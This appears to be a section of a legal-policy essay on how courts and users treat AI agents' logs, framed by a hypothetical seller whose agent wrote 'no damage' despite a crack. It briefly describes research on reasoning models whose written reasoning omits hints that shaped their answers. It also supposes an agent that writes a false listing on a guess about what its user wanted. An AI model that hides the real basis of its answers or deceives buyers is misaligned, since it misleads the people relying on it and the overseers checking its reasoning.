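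### Why prosecutors can get more than defendants

The inequality is greater in criminal cases if the evidence is in another person's account. Suppose prosecutors charge Mara with fraud, and her defence is that the buyer's agent had told him about the crack. Prosecutors can get a warrant for the buyer's log, but Mara's lawyer can't. Courts have also read the Stored Communications Act to block defence subpoenas to technology companies for the contents of another person's messages. According to *Life, Liberty, and Data Privacy*, they have done so even when the messages were essential to prove innocence and unavailable elsewhere.

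Mara could subpoena the buyer himself, but he might have deleted the log. Prosecutors must give the defence favourable evidence they hold, but they generally have no duty to search a company's records for it.

OpenAI's published procedures show the same gap. Its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) is not for users or "other civil or criminal litigants", and its page on subpoenas covers only civil cases, so neither covers a criminal defendant's subpoena. How easily prosecutors can get access varies by company. Stanford CIS notes that OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, while xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, refers more loosely in its policy to a "subpoena, court order, or warrant".

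Wexler (2021), a law professor, calls such rules "privacy asymmetries". She argues that they make it easier to find evidence of guilt than evidence of innocence, and that legislators probably created them unintentionally. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) agrees, and adds that criminal defendants are often poorly represented when legislators write privacy laws.

Wexler has also argued that the Act, properly read, doesn't block defence subpoenas. Didwania (2023), in *A Response to Professor Rebecca Wexler's "Privacy as Privilege"*, replies that this reading would also help "every other litigant" and would expose billions of people's intimate messages to frequent discovery. The risk is real, because if any litigant could subpoena a provider, the buyer's lawyer could subpoena Mara's directly. But Didwania's objection applies to a broad reading of the statute, not to equal treatment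 for defendants. Congress could add an exception for criminal defendants only, and require a judge to find that the material is important and not available elsewhere.

In 2024, the California Court of Appeal found another way around the Act in the case of Adrian Pina, who is accused of murdering his brother and wanted social media records from Snap and Meta. The court ruled that the Act's limits on disclosure don't protect the companies' records, because the companies access and use customers' data for their own business. The state's Supreme Court agreed to review the case that September and had all the written arguments by January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. It does not appear to have ruled yet.

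The reasoning could easily extend to companies that train their models on consumers' chats, although Stanford CIS and Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* both argue that the Act does cover chatbots. Extending it would help Mara get the buyer's log in her criminal case, but it would also help the buyer get Mara's log in the civil one. Users would lose the Act's protection against civil subpoenas in exchange for a right to other people's logs in criminal cases, which few of them will ever need.

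### What the agent's written reasoning proves

Getting a log doesn't guarantee that a court will use it, or that it should. The hardest entry to judge is the agent's note that Mara "probably wants the crack left out". The note is a guess about Mara, and it could also be wrong about why the agent wrote "no damage". The agent may have written that for some other reason, such as a pattern common in thousands of advertisements in its training data.

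Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this kind of error in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows why a lawyer shouldn't assume that a factor missing from the reasoning played no part in the answer.

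Before using the log, the buyer's lawyer would have to authenticate it by giving the court enough evidence to find that it is what the lawyer says it is. This is a low standard, which an expert's certificate may satisfy. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, stresses that an authentic output can still be unreliable. The current rule confuses authenticity with reliability because its test is whether a process "produces an accurate result". Some reformers have considered abolishing the rule, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines more than six years of federal rulings to work out the effects. In August 2026, ComplexDiscovery was still waiting for the first order to directly test the authentication of an agent's log.

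Mara couldn't defeat the log just by calling it a fake. The Committee has drafted, but not proposed, a rule on AI forgeries. Under that rule, she would have to present evidence of fabrication, and the buyer would then have to show that the log was more likely genuine than not. The Committee sees no urgent need for the rule. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported having dealt with deepfakes.

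The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. Judges often exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. The rule doesn't exclude Mara's question, because a party's own words are admissible against her. Her instruction to be honest should be admissible too, because a command doesn't assert a fact. If the buyer shows the jury only the question, another federal rule lets Mara insist on adding any other parts of the record that the jury should in fairness see at the same time.

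The hearsay rule applies to statements by people, so courts have admitted automatic output such as a map pin that Google Earth placed at a set of coordinates. The Committee thinks the rule probably doesn't fit AI output, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The hearsay rule therefore doesn't keep out the agent's note, even though Mara can't question the agent about its guess. If the buyer offers the note to prove what Mara wanted, it seems right for her to ask the judge to exclude it under Rule 403 as unfairly prejudicial.

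The note is more useful as evidence of what the agent did, and used that way it may even help Mara. If the agent had to guess what she wanted, she presumably hadn't told it to lie. Her lawyer could argue that the false words started with the agent, though the research on hidden reasons also applies to that argument.

### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

A federal rule on AI evidence might eventually help judges with such notes. In August 2025 the Committee published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. It would stop parties from avoiding the tests for expert evidence by presenting a machine's output without an expert. The Committee revised the draft in May 2026 after mixed comments, but decided not to take it forward yet. The revised version has these main requirements:

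- **Reliability.** The output must rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts of the case.
- **An expert.** Somebody must ordinarily explain how the system produced the output, though other proof may be enough in exceptional circumstances.
- **Notice.** The other side must have a fair chance to respond.

The draft note to the rule also suggests that judges consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. It recommends warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

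These would be sensible precautions for the agent's note, but the rule might not cover it. The rule applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it, such as a judgment that two works of art match. The jury decides whether Mara wanted to hide a crack, and in federal criminal trials experts may not give an opinion on whether a defendant had the mental state the crime requires. A judge should be at least as cautious about a machine's opinion. The rule also wouldn't apply to simple entries such as the time Mara clicked "Approve".

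The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version at least three years away. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the two AI rules are needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Mara's case would probably be heard in a state court, and state courts have their own rules, though most resemble the federal ones.

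### Do people hold back when they expect a record?

A complete record could also harm users long before any lawsuit if it makes them afraid to ask questions. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the 2013 Snowden revelations, depending on how the drop was measured, and the long-term trend turned downwards. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google search data from the United States and its 40 largest trading partners. Searches for terms that people rated as likely to get them into trouble with the US government fell by a few per cent, with the largest falls for terms that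 were also personally embarrassing.

Neither study randomly assigned people to be watched, so other events in 2013 may explain some of the change. Both studies also concern secret government surveillance, whereas Mara's risk is a lawsuit from a particular buyer. She had no reason to think about a lawsuit when she asked about the crack. Users who don't expect a dispute may not hold back at all.

Research on chatbots mostly suggests that people are more open with them. In *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues, 239 people talked to an animated interviewer about their health. The researchers told some that a computer was running it and others that a person was. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The difference depended on whether participants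 thought a person was listening at the time, and the experiment did not test the effect of a transcript that somebody might read later.

Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, argue that agents may lead people to disclose even more, because people respond to humanlike software as if they had a relationship with it. Unlike a friend, the software can store what users say indefinitely and pass it to a company. The researchers' argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that humanlike features can also make people uncomfortable and less forthcoming.

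People confide in chatbots even after agreeing to be recorded. To build *WildChat*, a collection of a million conversations released in 2024, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who let them collect anonymised transcripts. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues examined the collection in *Trust No Bot* and found information that could identify someone in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Users also wrote about their drug use and sexual preferences. These people had traded privacy for free access, so they may be less cautious than most.

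Some users are open with chatbots because they misunderstand the risk. In 2025 Jabari Kwesi and colleagues published interviews with 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some believed that the law protected these conversations as it protects medical records. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is, but the finding suggests that users could become less open as more of them hear about chats that ended up in court.

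None of these studies tests an agent. Nobody seems to have told one group of users that an opponent could obtain their agent's log, told another that no log existed, and compared what the two groups asked. That experiment would be useful, particularly if it also measured whether people got worse results because they withheld information the agent needed. For now, it is plausible but unproven that logs make users less open with their agents. Even if the effect is weak, logs could still harm users, because those who hold nothing back leave the most in their logs.

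There is also little evidence that users move to tools that keep no record. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, grew from under 2 million searches a day to about 3 million within weeks of the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Google was handling billions a day at the time. Switching would be harder for an agent's user, since an agent with no memory of earlier tasks is less useful.

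### Does recording improve behaviour?

Records might also make people more careful, which would benefit users as well as the people they deal with. In 2000, Peter Wouters and John Bos published a trial that tested this with drivers in Belgium and the Netherlands. About 270 of the 840 company vehicles in the trial had data recorders, which were associated with about 20% fewer accidents.

Later trials suggest that recording does little unless somebody acts on the record. Jennifer Bell and colleagues (2017) installed monitors in 315 commercial vehicles for about two years. Risky driving didn't fall significantly more with warning lights in the cab than in a control group. When supervisors also watched video of the incidents with drivers and coached them, the odds of risky driving fell by about 48% relative to the control group.

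In 2010, Charles Farmer, Bevan Kirley and Anne McCartt ran a 24-week trial with 84 newly licensed American teenagers. They compared combinations of in-car alerts and reports to parents. Speeding fell consistently only when the teenagers got an alert, knew that their parents received reports, and believed that a speeding incident would not be reported if they slowed down in time.

If nobody opens the log until a lawsuit, Mara gets no such chance to correct herself. The closest equivalent would be a warning, before she clicked "Approve", that the listing said "no damage" although she had asked about a crack. She could then fix the listing before anyone relied on it. The software could give this warning without sending her question to anyone else or keeping it after the sale.
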